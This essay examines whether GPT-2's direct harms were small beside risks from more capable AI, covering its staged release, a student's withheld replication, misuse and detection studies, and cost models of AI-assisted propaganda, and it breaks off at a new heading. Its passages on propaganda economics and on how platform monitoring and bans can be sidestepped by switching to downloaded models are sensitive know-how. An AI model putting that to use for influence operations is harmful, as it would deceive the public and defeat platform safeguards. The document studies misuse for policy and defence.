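# Are the direct harms of a text-generation model small compared with the risks of far more capable AI?

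## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

A text-generation model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text. A user types an opening line, and the program adds a likely next word, then repeats the process until it has written a paragraph or a page. In February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced a model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared that people would misuse it. Many researchers objected. Some who defended the decision conceded that GPT-2 itself could do little harm. They cared about the habits AI researchers would form before somebody built a system that could do enormous harm.

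The defence compares the damage from one program that writes passable prose with the damage from machines that nobody had yet built. These are very different, but the defence assumes a link between them.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word from all the words before it, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post in which OpenAI announced it. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without having to train their own, so fully releasing a model means letting anyone download its weights.

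One sample in the announcement began with two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the text as a news report and invented an evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who comes upon a small valley with his companions. This was startling in 2019, but the model also made mistakes, such as writing about fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that it produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and said it could do badly on technical ones. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of its class from scratch at around $20.

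In the announcement, OpenAI listed four misuses it could foresee: misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money). The company therefore published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It called the decision "an experiment" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It believed that AI researchers would eventually have to settle what they should and should not publish, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long been trying to do. It also expected that other groups would be able to reproduce the model, so withholding it would only limit who did so first and leave more time for discussion.

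In May 2019 OpenAI gave the arrangement a name, staged release: smaller versions first and larger ones later, with time in between to look for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company's report on the exercise, give the sequence as follows. (OpenAI's first posts put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

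| Release, 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for sampling |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a model contract for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

A few research partners, including Cornell University, had earlier access to the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. But in August two graduate students at Brown University put their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 online, and in September a team at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model.

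The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last release of GPT-2 to 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and larger models were already public, so withholding the last version could hardly keep the capability from anyone determined to have it. The company said it had kept to its timetable anyway, to give the developers of future powerful models a test case. Concern about GPT-2 itself had almost disappeared from its reasoning.

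People at OpenAI had thought from the start about the example that withholding GPT-2 would set. In 2018 a group of academics and OpenAI staff had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that urged researchers to take the possible misuse of their work seriously and raised the question of whether to delay some publications. Its lead author then joined OpenAI and had a large part in the GPT-2 decision, as *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai website, pointed out that same week. The best record of what OpenAI's staff were thinking is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, for which he interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, called "Cameron" in the thesis, told him that the company withheld GPT-2 partly for fear of misuse and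 partly as "a symbolic thing". Cameron said that progress would only get faster, and that if researchers did not begin to change their publication habits now, "when it will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would be very important.

The fear of misuse was real too. Colleagues told Cameron not to release anything before the American midterm elections of November 2018, and he remembers generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport that winter and being alarmed at how good it had become. People at OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before Google did, because Google researchers had just mentioned generating long, realistic articles as an exciting prospect. So OpenAI had at least two reasons to withhold the model, and its announcement led with misuse. The argument that set misuse aside and rested the whole case on the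 example came from an outsider who was trying to talk a student out of something.

### The student who changed his mind

The student was Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2. He had taught himself most of what he knew about the subject. According to his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the work took about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. A Google programme for researchers lent him the expensive hardware for free, and the final training run took around a week. He later told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80% of what he needed. He said he would release the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

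He had several motives. He thought of himself as a hacker, distrusted authority, and saw OpenAI's caution as a big organisation hoarding information. He also admitted to Shevlane that the mystery OpenAI had created around GPT-2 made copying it much cooler. In a companion essay, he argued that release might help people learn to deal with misinformation, and he asked readers to prove him wrong.

Leahy emailed OpenAI as he published, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. They were friendly, and Clark described possible misuse in more detail than the announcement had, citing Russia's disinformation campaign around the annexation of Crimea as one example. The call shifted Leahy's estimate of the harm somewhat, but he was still inclined to release the model afterward.

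Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which does theoretical work on building superintelligent systems safely. Shlegeris took the opposite position from Clark. He told Shevlane that he had begun by saying he did not think the direct effects of release would be very bad. The harm from a tool for producing "babbling text" was, he said, "pretty small compared to the risks associated with way more powerful AI systems". He worried that laboratories might one day build such systems and rush to release them before anyone had made them safe. A custom of releasing models slowly would reduce the pressure to rush, and OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was an early attempt to start one.

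Leahy changed his mind at once. He saw a small chance that the GPT-2 affair would become a case study in how AI researchers set norms, and he did not want to be famous as the first person to break one. On 13 June, a week after his first post, he announced that he would not publish because, he said, somebody would sooner or later create something truly dangerous, and researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He thought others should be patient with a researcher who says "I'm not sure about this, give me time", even if the worry proves mistaken, whereas the custom at the time was to publish everything and mock those who did not. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself, but Shlegeris had persuaded him that his opinion of it was irrelevant.

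His model turned out to barely work. In an *Addendum* (2019) posted the same day, Leahy compared its scores with GPT-2's on three standard tests. The scores are in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well, on average, as a random guess among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. The last column gives the best results before GPT-2, from OpenAI's announcement.

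| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Best before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a word that depends on a long stretch of earlier text, and people score a perplexity of about 1 to 2 on it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability that a model gave to the correct next word. GPT-2 therefore gave the right word on LAMBADA an average probability of about 12%, and Leahy's copy about 1%. On all three tests, the copy did worse than systems that GPT-2 had just overtaken. Leahy attributed this to differences in how he had set up the training, and doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

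Leahy gave two reasons for withholding his model anyway. Someone better equipped might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, so the effect of release would be small but probably not zero. Release would also undercut his message. The second reason was consistent with his doubts about the model, because he was withholding it to support a custom of caution rather than because it was dangerous, and even a bad model could serve that purpose.

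In a forum discussion, one commenter called Leahy's decision not to release the model purely symbolic, since release carried no real risk. The commenter wrote that Leahy had announced something momentous, discovered that it did not work, and picked the ending that let him feel part of history. Another participant replied that Leahy's published reasons were good, and that he had not changed his plan after an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI, which would be odd if he wanted status. Leahy agreed that the gesture was symbolic. This does little to weaken the argument, because Shlegeris had recommended the gesture for what it would signal, but it does show how little Leahy gave up. He had also already put a smaller model online, slightly larger than OpenAI's May release, and he left it there. The episode does not show whether a student with a working copy, and something to gain from it, would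 have made the same decision.

Still, the case study he had imagined did happen on a modest scale. Solaiman and colleagues mentioned his change of mind in a footnote. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, retold the story as a particularly interesting case. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, wrote that he had held back "precisely to help forge responsible release norms".

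### The same thought from someone who did fear GPT-2

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, reached a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He was answering an open letter in the same magazine, *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zelikman wrote that researchers should debate publication using "lower-consequence examples", so that expectations and guidelines exist when the harder cases arrive. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example" and said it would be foolish to wait for Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, before starting that debate.

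Zelikman, though, thought GPT-2 "could make [the internet] a much worse place", chiefly through astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. In 2017 the American telecoms regulator had received floods of fake comments against net neutrality, which were discovered because they followed nearly the same templates. A text generator could word each fake differently. Zelikman also differed from Shlegeris on how the example of withholding the model would work. Shlegeris was thinking about laboratories' incentives, while Zelikman did not expect the field to regulate itself completely and valued the refusal to release because the attention it drew might lead to laws.

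### The argument in steps

A direct harm is harm that comes from using a particular model, whether or not the user intends it, such as a fraud victim's losses or a reader's false belief. An indirect effect is a change that a release decision makes to later models, norms, research or policy. A precedent is an earlier decision that changes what people later expect, accept or do in similar cases. Setting a precedent is one way to have an indirect effect. Leahy worried about an indirect effect that didn't involve precedent, which was that a stranger might use his weak copy as a shortcut to a stronger model.

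With these terms, the argument that Shlegeris put to Leahy runs as follows.

1. Releasing this model would add little direct harm, beyond what people could already do with the tools they have.
2. Later AI systems could do vastly more harm, up to killing very many people or permanently damaging humanity's prospects.
3. How people handle this model affects how they will handle those later systems.
4. So people should judge the decision about this model mainly by its effect as a precedent.

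The argument depends mostly on step 3. Someone can accept the first two steps and still have no reason to care about GPT-2. The larger risk matters to the decision about GPT-2 only if the two are linked, and the link has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever direct harm or benefit the model brings. The argument's defenders described that link differently. Leahy pointed to what researchers praise and ridicule, Shlegeris to the pressure on laboratories to hurry, Zelikman to legislation, and Cameron to practice. Any one of these accounts could be wrong even if the others were right.

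Step 1 is less essential to the argument than it looks. Zelikman rejected it, at least in part, and still thought the example worth setting. If GPT-2 was dangerous in itself, that was a second reason to withhold it. With step 1, a proponent can answer critics who find the whole fuss absurd by agreeing that the model is weak but denying that this settles the matter.

The four steps make the precedent the main consideration but don't settle which precedent is good, so they don't in themselves favour withholding a model. Shlegeris wanted caution to become the custom, so for him they counted against release. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles so that researchers can learn to detect them, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because defenders who cannot study a model will have no defence when an adversary builds a better one.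 Anyone who shares that view and accepts the four steps should want GPT-2 released early, so that openness becomes the habit before stronger models arrive. Leahy himself later co-founded EleutherAI, a research group whose *Why Release a Large Language Model* cites his writing in its case for publishing.

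## How much harm did GPT-2 itself do?

OpenAI spent nine months looking for misuse of GPT-2 and found almost none. This is the main evidence for the argument's first step, that releasing the model would add little direct harm. It deserves some suspicion because OpenAI could watch only a few kinds of people and kept the strongest version of the model private for nearly the whole period. The findings from OpenAI and its partners about the text GPT-2 produced are more useful, as is the record of the years after 2019.

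### Could the text fool people?

Readers often found GPT-2's news articles credible. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch had GPT-2 continue the opening of a real New York Times article. They kept the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts and showed them to readers. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers called the articles from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for the newspaper's own articles. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group judged the machine's articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones.

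Kreps and McCain ran a second study without hand-picking, since a small propaganda office could choose the best of 20 outputs by hand but a spammer with 10,000 messages to send could not. Each of the three larger models generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added up the ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

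| Parameters | Mean credibility (1–10) |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The largest model's score is equivalent to about 3 out of 4 on each question. Its lead over the 774-million-parameter model was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave the small gap as a reason for releasing the largest model.

In their comments, one reader noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars, while another thought a story by the same model "seemed very well researched". Many people who spotted errors explained them away because the plot sounded plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none said that the story had no human author.

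GPT-2 could write a false article that many people would find credible. People could already write such articles themselves, and the studies did not test whether anyone voted differently or lost money as a result of reading GPT-2's.

### Extremist text, and the trouble with catching it

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) tested whether extremists could make GPT-2 write propaganda. They fine-tuned four copies of the model, training each a little further on a small set of texts so that it would pick up their style and subject. One set contained manifestos by white supremacist killers, and the others contained speeches by the leader of Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings. Each copy then produced about 50 passages that began "The greatest danger facing the world today is".

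The results were recognisable but erratic. The jihadist copy produced a call to support the caliphate in the right vocabulary, then drifted into something about coloured edges wiped from a man's teeth. The white supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one killer had set out the case against Christianity in a manifesto in order to rebut it. CTEC compared keywords and topics, which showed that the text sounded right, but had not yet tested whether it would convince anybody. It may not need to, because CTEC pointed out that extremists often want to swamp the comments under a video, where a post only has to be roughly on topic.

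The quality of GPT-2's text would matter less if platforms could reliably detect it. OpenAI built a detector that distinguished the full model's writing from ordinary web pages with about 95% accuracy. But half of the test passages came from GPT-2, whereas people write most of what a platform receives. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts, and the detector erred equally often on human and machine text, it would correctly flag about 9,500 GPT-2 posts and wrongly flag about 49,500 human ones.

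| Accuracy | GPT-2 posts caught (of 10,000) | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

If 1% of posts were machine-written, about five in six of the posts flagged by a detector with 95% accuracy would be by real people. OpenAI thought that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Real conditions were also harder than the test. Accuracy fell to around 90% for 70-word passages, and an earlier, simpler detector was only 76% accurate after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

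A weak detector can still expose a campaign. CTEC tested a public detector built on Grover, the fake-news model, on its machine-generated extremist text. The detector missed most of it but almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. If it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an analyst would have reason to examine that network more closely. Platforms also catch fake accounts without reading their posts, by checking how fast an account writes or how many accounts share one internet address.

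### What could OpenAI's search have missed?

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups by skill. The least skilled were curious or ideologically driven people with few resources. The middle group could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool, and the most skilled were well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. OpenAI's staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate.

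People on those forums discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February headlines, but they were discussing it less by mid-May. They showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code, and only a few explicit public plans for misuse.

This is decent evidence about amateurs but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, very weak evidence about the top group, who do not plan operations on open forums. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but they did not say for what purpose.

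OpenAI's search could also miss small-scale misuse. Nobody could reliably identify text written by GPT-2, so OpenAI looked for discussion and code that suggested people were preparing to misuse it. A shopkeeper who used the model to write a dozen fake reviews would have left no such evidence. OpenAI published its findings on the day it released the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so they cover the smaller models and, at most, a few months of an outside copy of the large one. They could not show what people would do with the full model once anyone could download it.

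### Clark's second look

In June 2024, Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team and was then at Anthropic, a rival company, reviewed OpenAI's predictions in his newsletter *Import AI* (2024). He wrote that people had "absolutely" used AI to produce misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He also thought the effects had so far been less significant than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI had not listed, which was filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

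Clark blames the error on OpenAI having asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology. Very few organisations have that much skill, he writes, even among intelligence agencies. Most people who might misuse a text generator had to wait for one with a simple interface, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news, but Clark regrets that it warned about impersonation without running one.

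The interface explanation is probably incomplete. In May 2019 a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone try the public versions of GPT-2 by typing into a box, and OpenAI still saw no wave of abuse. Quality must have mattered too, because a tool saves a spammer little work if its output needs constant checking. Solaiman and colleagues thought at the time that it was difficult to make a language model produce convincing template messages without a person checking them.

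Clark gives no count of cases, so his verdict is a well-placed insider's impression. He was also judging his own old forecast, and he concedes more to his critics than he had to. Together with the 2019 search, his verdict supports a fairly confident view that GPT-2 did little deliberate harm that anyone noticed. It also undermines a cruder version of step 1, that the predicted misuse was fantasy, because the kinds of misuse OpenAI listed largely did occur, though later than it expected.

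### How much of the harm would have happened anyway?

Even a complete record of GPT-2's misuse would overstate the harm its release caused, because some abusers would have done the same harm by other means. Marginal harm is the harm that occurs with a model's release minus the harm that would have occurred anyway with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of models whose weights anyone can download. Zelikman's worry about fake grassroots comments is a good case for trying out these steps.

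1. *Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.* Suppose a lobbying group wants a regulator to receive 100,000 comments that appear to come from ordinary citizens.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* People had already done this with templates in 2017. Others ran content farms with paid writers.
3. *Establish the existing defences.* Repeated wording gave the 2017 comments away. On social media, the timing of posts and the links between accounts can expose fakes whatever their wording.
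4. *Look for evidence of what the model adds.* GPT-2 could word each comment differently, which would defeat a search for repeated wording. That is a real addition for a group that cannot afford writers, and a smaller one for a group that can.
5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* They could train detectors, with the limits described above, and rely more on evidence about who is posting.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* In 2019 nobody knew how quickly such models would become cheaper, or how soon a lobbyist with no technical training could use one.

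In this case the marginal harm is above zero, so Zelikman had a point. Its size depends on the comparison in step 4. The full GPT-2 adds the whole ability to vary the wording with little effort if the alternative is a world without text generators. But the 774-million-parameter version was public from August 2019, and compared with that version, the full model adds 0.19 points on a ten-point credibility scale.

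Kapoor and colleagues assessed two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk to automated searches for software security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They said this assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Once someone has tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts can easily use it, and good defences are hard to find. A single verdict on a model's harm would therefore miss large differences between types of misuse. They also examined seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

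Their method can support step 1 of the argument, but it is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh risks against benefits or account for precedent, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Its designers also explicitly excluded scenarios in which AI systems take over.

### How long could withholding GPT-2 delay anyone?

For a technology that others can copy, withholding mostly buys time. If the full model would cause harm at a rate of *r₁* per month once public, and people would cause harm at a rate of *r₀* with the tools they already have, then withholding it for *T* months before an equally good copy appears prevents roughly

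(*r₁* − *r₀*) × *T*.

The evidence so far suggests that the first factor was small for GPT-2. The second was small too, at least for anyone with money.

The day after GPT-2 was announced, Jeremy Howard estimated the cost of reproducing it in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written for fast.ai. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so he assumed it would take 80 processors a month. Renting ten eight-processor servers for that month would cost about $5,300 each, or around $50,000 in total, and he allowed for twice that to cover trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. Howard expected at least a couple of months to pass before anyone succeeded.

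He thought the delay was worthwhile because it gave people time to prepare, but that the greatest danger came from those who could easily pay, such as a foreign government trying to swing an election. OpenAI largely agreed, and expected its staged release to affect mainly abusers with low or moderate skill. It also said the least skilled could not have done much with the model anyway. So withholding the model could really hinder only the moderately skilled, the would-be builders of spam tools.

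By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. None of the groups had published a full-sized copy. Later that month the two Brown University students put theirs online under the name OpenGPT-2. The public had waited about six months for a model of GPT-2's size, and OpenAI released its own two to three months later.

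Six months may understate the delay, because a model of the right size can still be a bad copy. Leahy's copy had the full 1.5 billion parameters but predicted text far less accurately than GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, nevertheless told MIT Technology Review that the work was very easy to replicate (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). OpenAI's announcement probably shortened the delay. Howard observed that the hard part in technology is usually showing that something can be done, and OpenAI had shown it. Clark suspects that the refusal to publish also encouraged some of the copies.

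Withholding the model also risked hindering defenders. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own text. Grover's developers had made a similar case. OpenAI's experiments partly contradict this. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model built to analyse text rather than generate it, and beat a detector of equal size made from GPT-2. Defenders did need many samples of GPT-2's output to train detectors, but OpenAI had published samples from all four model sizes in May. Researchers who wanted to test fine-tuned versions still needed the model itself.

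The cost of reproducing GPT-2 then fell sharply. Clark started from a public guess that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train and estimated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024. To be safe, he doubled both figures, to $100,000 and $500. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes in *31st January 2026*, put OpenAI's original cost at about $43,000, close to Howard's estimate. He reported that his nanochat project had trained a model that scored higher than GPT-2 across a set of 22 tests, in about three hours for about $73. The cost had therefore fallen by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. The software company Apidog reports a later nanochat record of 1.65 hours and $48 on its blog, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence for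 the exact price.

At such prices, keeping GPT-2 secret in 2026 would protect nobody. The original decision may still have been reasonable, since a delay can be useful while it lasts, but the direct benefit of withholding GPT-2 was at best a few months' protection against moderately skilled people.

### Was GPT-2 another Photoshop?

The critics of 2019 had a broader reason to expect little harm. Hugh Zhang, who wrote the open letter to OpenAI in The Gradient, divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked images. Zhang argued that knowing about a destructive technology doesn't protect people from it, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible, so the best defence is to publicise the technology. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could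 be altered. By the time any schoolchild could use Photoshop, the public had learned to doubt pictures, and society had come through "relatively unscathed".

Zhang was less absolute about release than his title suggests. He accepted a short delay between the paper and the code for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and he asked OpenAI to name a release date in the near future. OpenAI's later actions were fairly close to this, apart from the date.

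The comparison has some merit, but it leaves out harms that scepticism cannot prevent. Kapoor and colleagues note that people have long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent. The victim suffers even if every viewer knows that the picture is fake. "Relatively unscathed" describes society as a whole and may not describe the people in those pictures.

Zelikman, replying in The Gradient, conceded only that comparisons with Photoshop "may seem relevant", and his example of fake grassroots support suggests why they fall short. A wary viewer can reject the false claim in a doctored photograph, but a fake comment to a regulator may contain nothing false or even unusual. The deception lies in how many people appear to agree. An official who distrusts every comment can avoid being fooled, but will then also discount comments from real citizens.

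Zhang's remedy also takes time to work. In the Cornell study, none of the readers who explained their ratings considered that a machine might have written the text, even though newspapers around the world had covered GPT-2 months earlier. OpenAI hoped that releasing GPT-2 slowly would give people time to become slightly more suspicious of all text. That suspicion is itself a harm, though a small one for each reader.

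### Harms that were not on the list

The four misuses OpenAI listed all involve someone who means to deceive or abuse, but GPT-2 could also do harm without such a person. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 had memorised parts of its training text and could repeat them word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Because that text came from public web pages, GPT-2 added less harm to privacy than a model trained on private messages would. The harm was still real, because even if a website agrees to take down a page with someone's phone number on it, nobody can remove the number from every downloaded copy of the model.

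Another study from 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts* by Samuel Gehman and colleagues, found that GPT-2 and similar models could produce insulting or hateful text even from harmless opening words. Someone who built a chatbot or a writing aid on GPT-2 could therefore expose users to abuse without intending to. In its own tests, which Solaiman and colleagues describe, OpenAI had found milder problems, such as a strong association between the word "criminal" and men. The model was also poor at languages other than English. Given a Bangla sentence about eating two bananas a day, the 774-million-parameter version produced either gibberish or an English passage about gender roles.

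These were laboratory findings, and neither Carlini's group nor Gehman's tried to count the people GPT-2 had hurt. But monitoring extremist forums would never have revealed these problems. Withholding the largest model also did little to address them, because OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the 774-million-parameter version and the full one.

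## How much do text-generation models now help people who mean harm?

GPT-2's record is not enough to judge how much harm later models do, because they write far better and anyone who can type can use them. It is easy to mistake a capability for a harm, so for propaganda, persuasion and fraud it helps to ask separately whether a model can do the work, whether people use it that way, and whether anyone ends up worse off. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fake letter from a bank even if no fraudster uses it for that. A fraudster may also use it every day but rob only people he would have robbed with letters he wrote himself. The evidence on capability is much better than the evidence on consequences.

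### What does a propagandist save?

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a language model would save a propagandist money on short social media posts. The cost of a post written by a person is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour. From job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of about 44 cents a post.

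With a model, the worker stops writing and checks drafts instead. This adds three quantities: *α*, how many times faster she can produce and check a draft than write a post; *IC*, the cost of running the model for one draft; and *p*, the share of drafts that are usable after a light edit at most. The model saves money when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

The left side divides the cost of a draft by the share that are usable, because the propagandist also pays for the drafts she throws away. Running the model costs only about a cent, so the result depends mainly on whether *α* is greater than 1/*p*. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and can either write 15 posts or check 90 drafts in that hour, so a post she writes by hand costs her employer 36 cents.

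| Share of drafts usable | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71 cents |
| 25% | 28 cents |
| 50% | 14 cents |
| 75% | 9 cents |

Musser did not know the true values, so he drew 10,000 random combinations from his ranges. On average, the model began to save money once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

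The threshold may help explain why GPT-2 attracted so few propagandists. Kreps and McCain had kept three or four of every 20 GPT-2 articles, or 15% to 20%. Other researchers used GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, to generate 18 articles meant to make the same claims as real propaganda, and Musser notes that they judged only two irrelevant. The comparison is rough because the two teams applied different standards, but it suggests that one generation of a model can be not worth using for propaganda and the next well worth using.

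Musser also asked whether a company could deter propagandists by monitoring its model and banning them. He assumed that each ban would lose the propagandist half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If her only alternative is to write by hand, and 75% of drafts are usable, the company has to catch about 4% of drafts to make her stop using the model. If she can download a model that is 90% as good, she will switch once the company catches about 0.2% of drafts, and catching more will not add to her costs. Over 10 million posts, perfect monitoring could cost her up to about $3.5 million if she has no other model, but less than $250,000 if she has the slightly worse one.

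A propagandist would rarely train a model from scratch. By Musser's figures, training one for $4.6 million would be cheaper overall than adapting a free model for $600 only if the campaign ran to more than about 410 million posts. Propagandists therefore depend on models that other people release.

The calculation covers only the cost of writing. Running a large set of fake accounts may cost more, and Musser doubts that propagandists always choose the cheapest method. How much harm a $3 million saving does depends on how the propagandist uses the money. Some evidence suggests that lower costs have brought in new competitors. Shawn Eib, who leads investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was letting many more firms sell disinformation services.

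### A propaganda site switches to GPT-3

DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were fictional and it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from partisan outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the source. Around 20 September they began using a language model to rewrite articles, many from Fox News, with the slant they wanted. One published article included a notice that GPT-3 had written it. Others included fragments of the operators' instructions, such as a note that the piece took a cynical tone towards NATO.

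Because the change was abrupt, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues could compare the site before and after it (*Generative propaganda*, 2025). They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. They left out two slow months just before the switch, and including them would have made the increase look larger. The operators also used AI to score articles and probably to choose which ones to rewrite, so it may have saved them time on more than the writing.

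The researchers argue that the site's range of subjects grew too. They used a program to identify 28 topics in the articles and estimate the share *pᵢ* of each article that belonged to each topic, then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads across more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which could happen without the site covering anything new. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth, because once a model could add the slant, the operators no longer had to rely on outlets that already had it. In a separate test, the researchers found much more coverage of guns and crime, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel, though they could not tell whether the operators intended this.

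To measure persuasion, Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. The earlier articles were copied from other outlets, so the model's articles were roughly as persuasive as those of partisan publishers.

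The model could do the work, and a state-backed operation used it for months. Its effect on the public is much less clear. The survey measured agreement right after reading, and the study did not estimate how many people read the site or changed their vote. The study also could not rule out that something else changed inside the operation in September.

But testing the articles one at a time may miss their main use. DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, among them members of Congress, repeated on social media. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted and think the rewritten news mostly served to make the site look like a working newspaper to visitors who followed a link. Dull but competent text is enough for that. Several similar sites appeared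 soon after the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023.

### Small models that anyone can run

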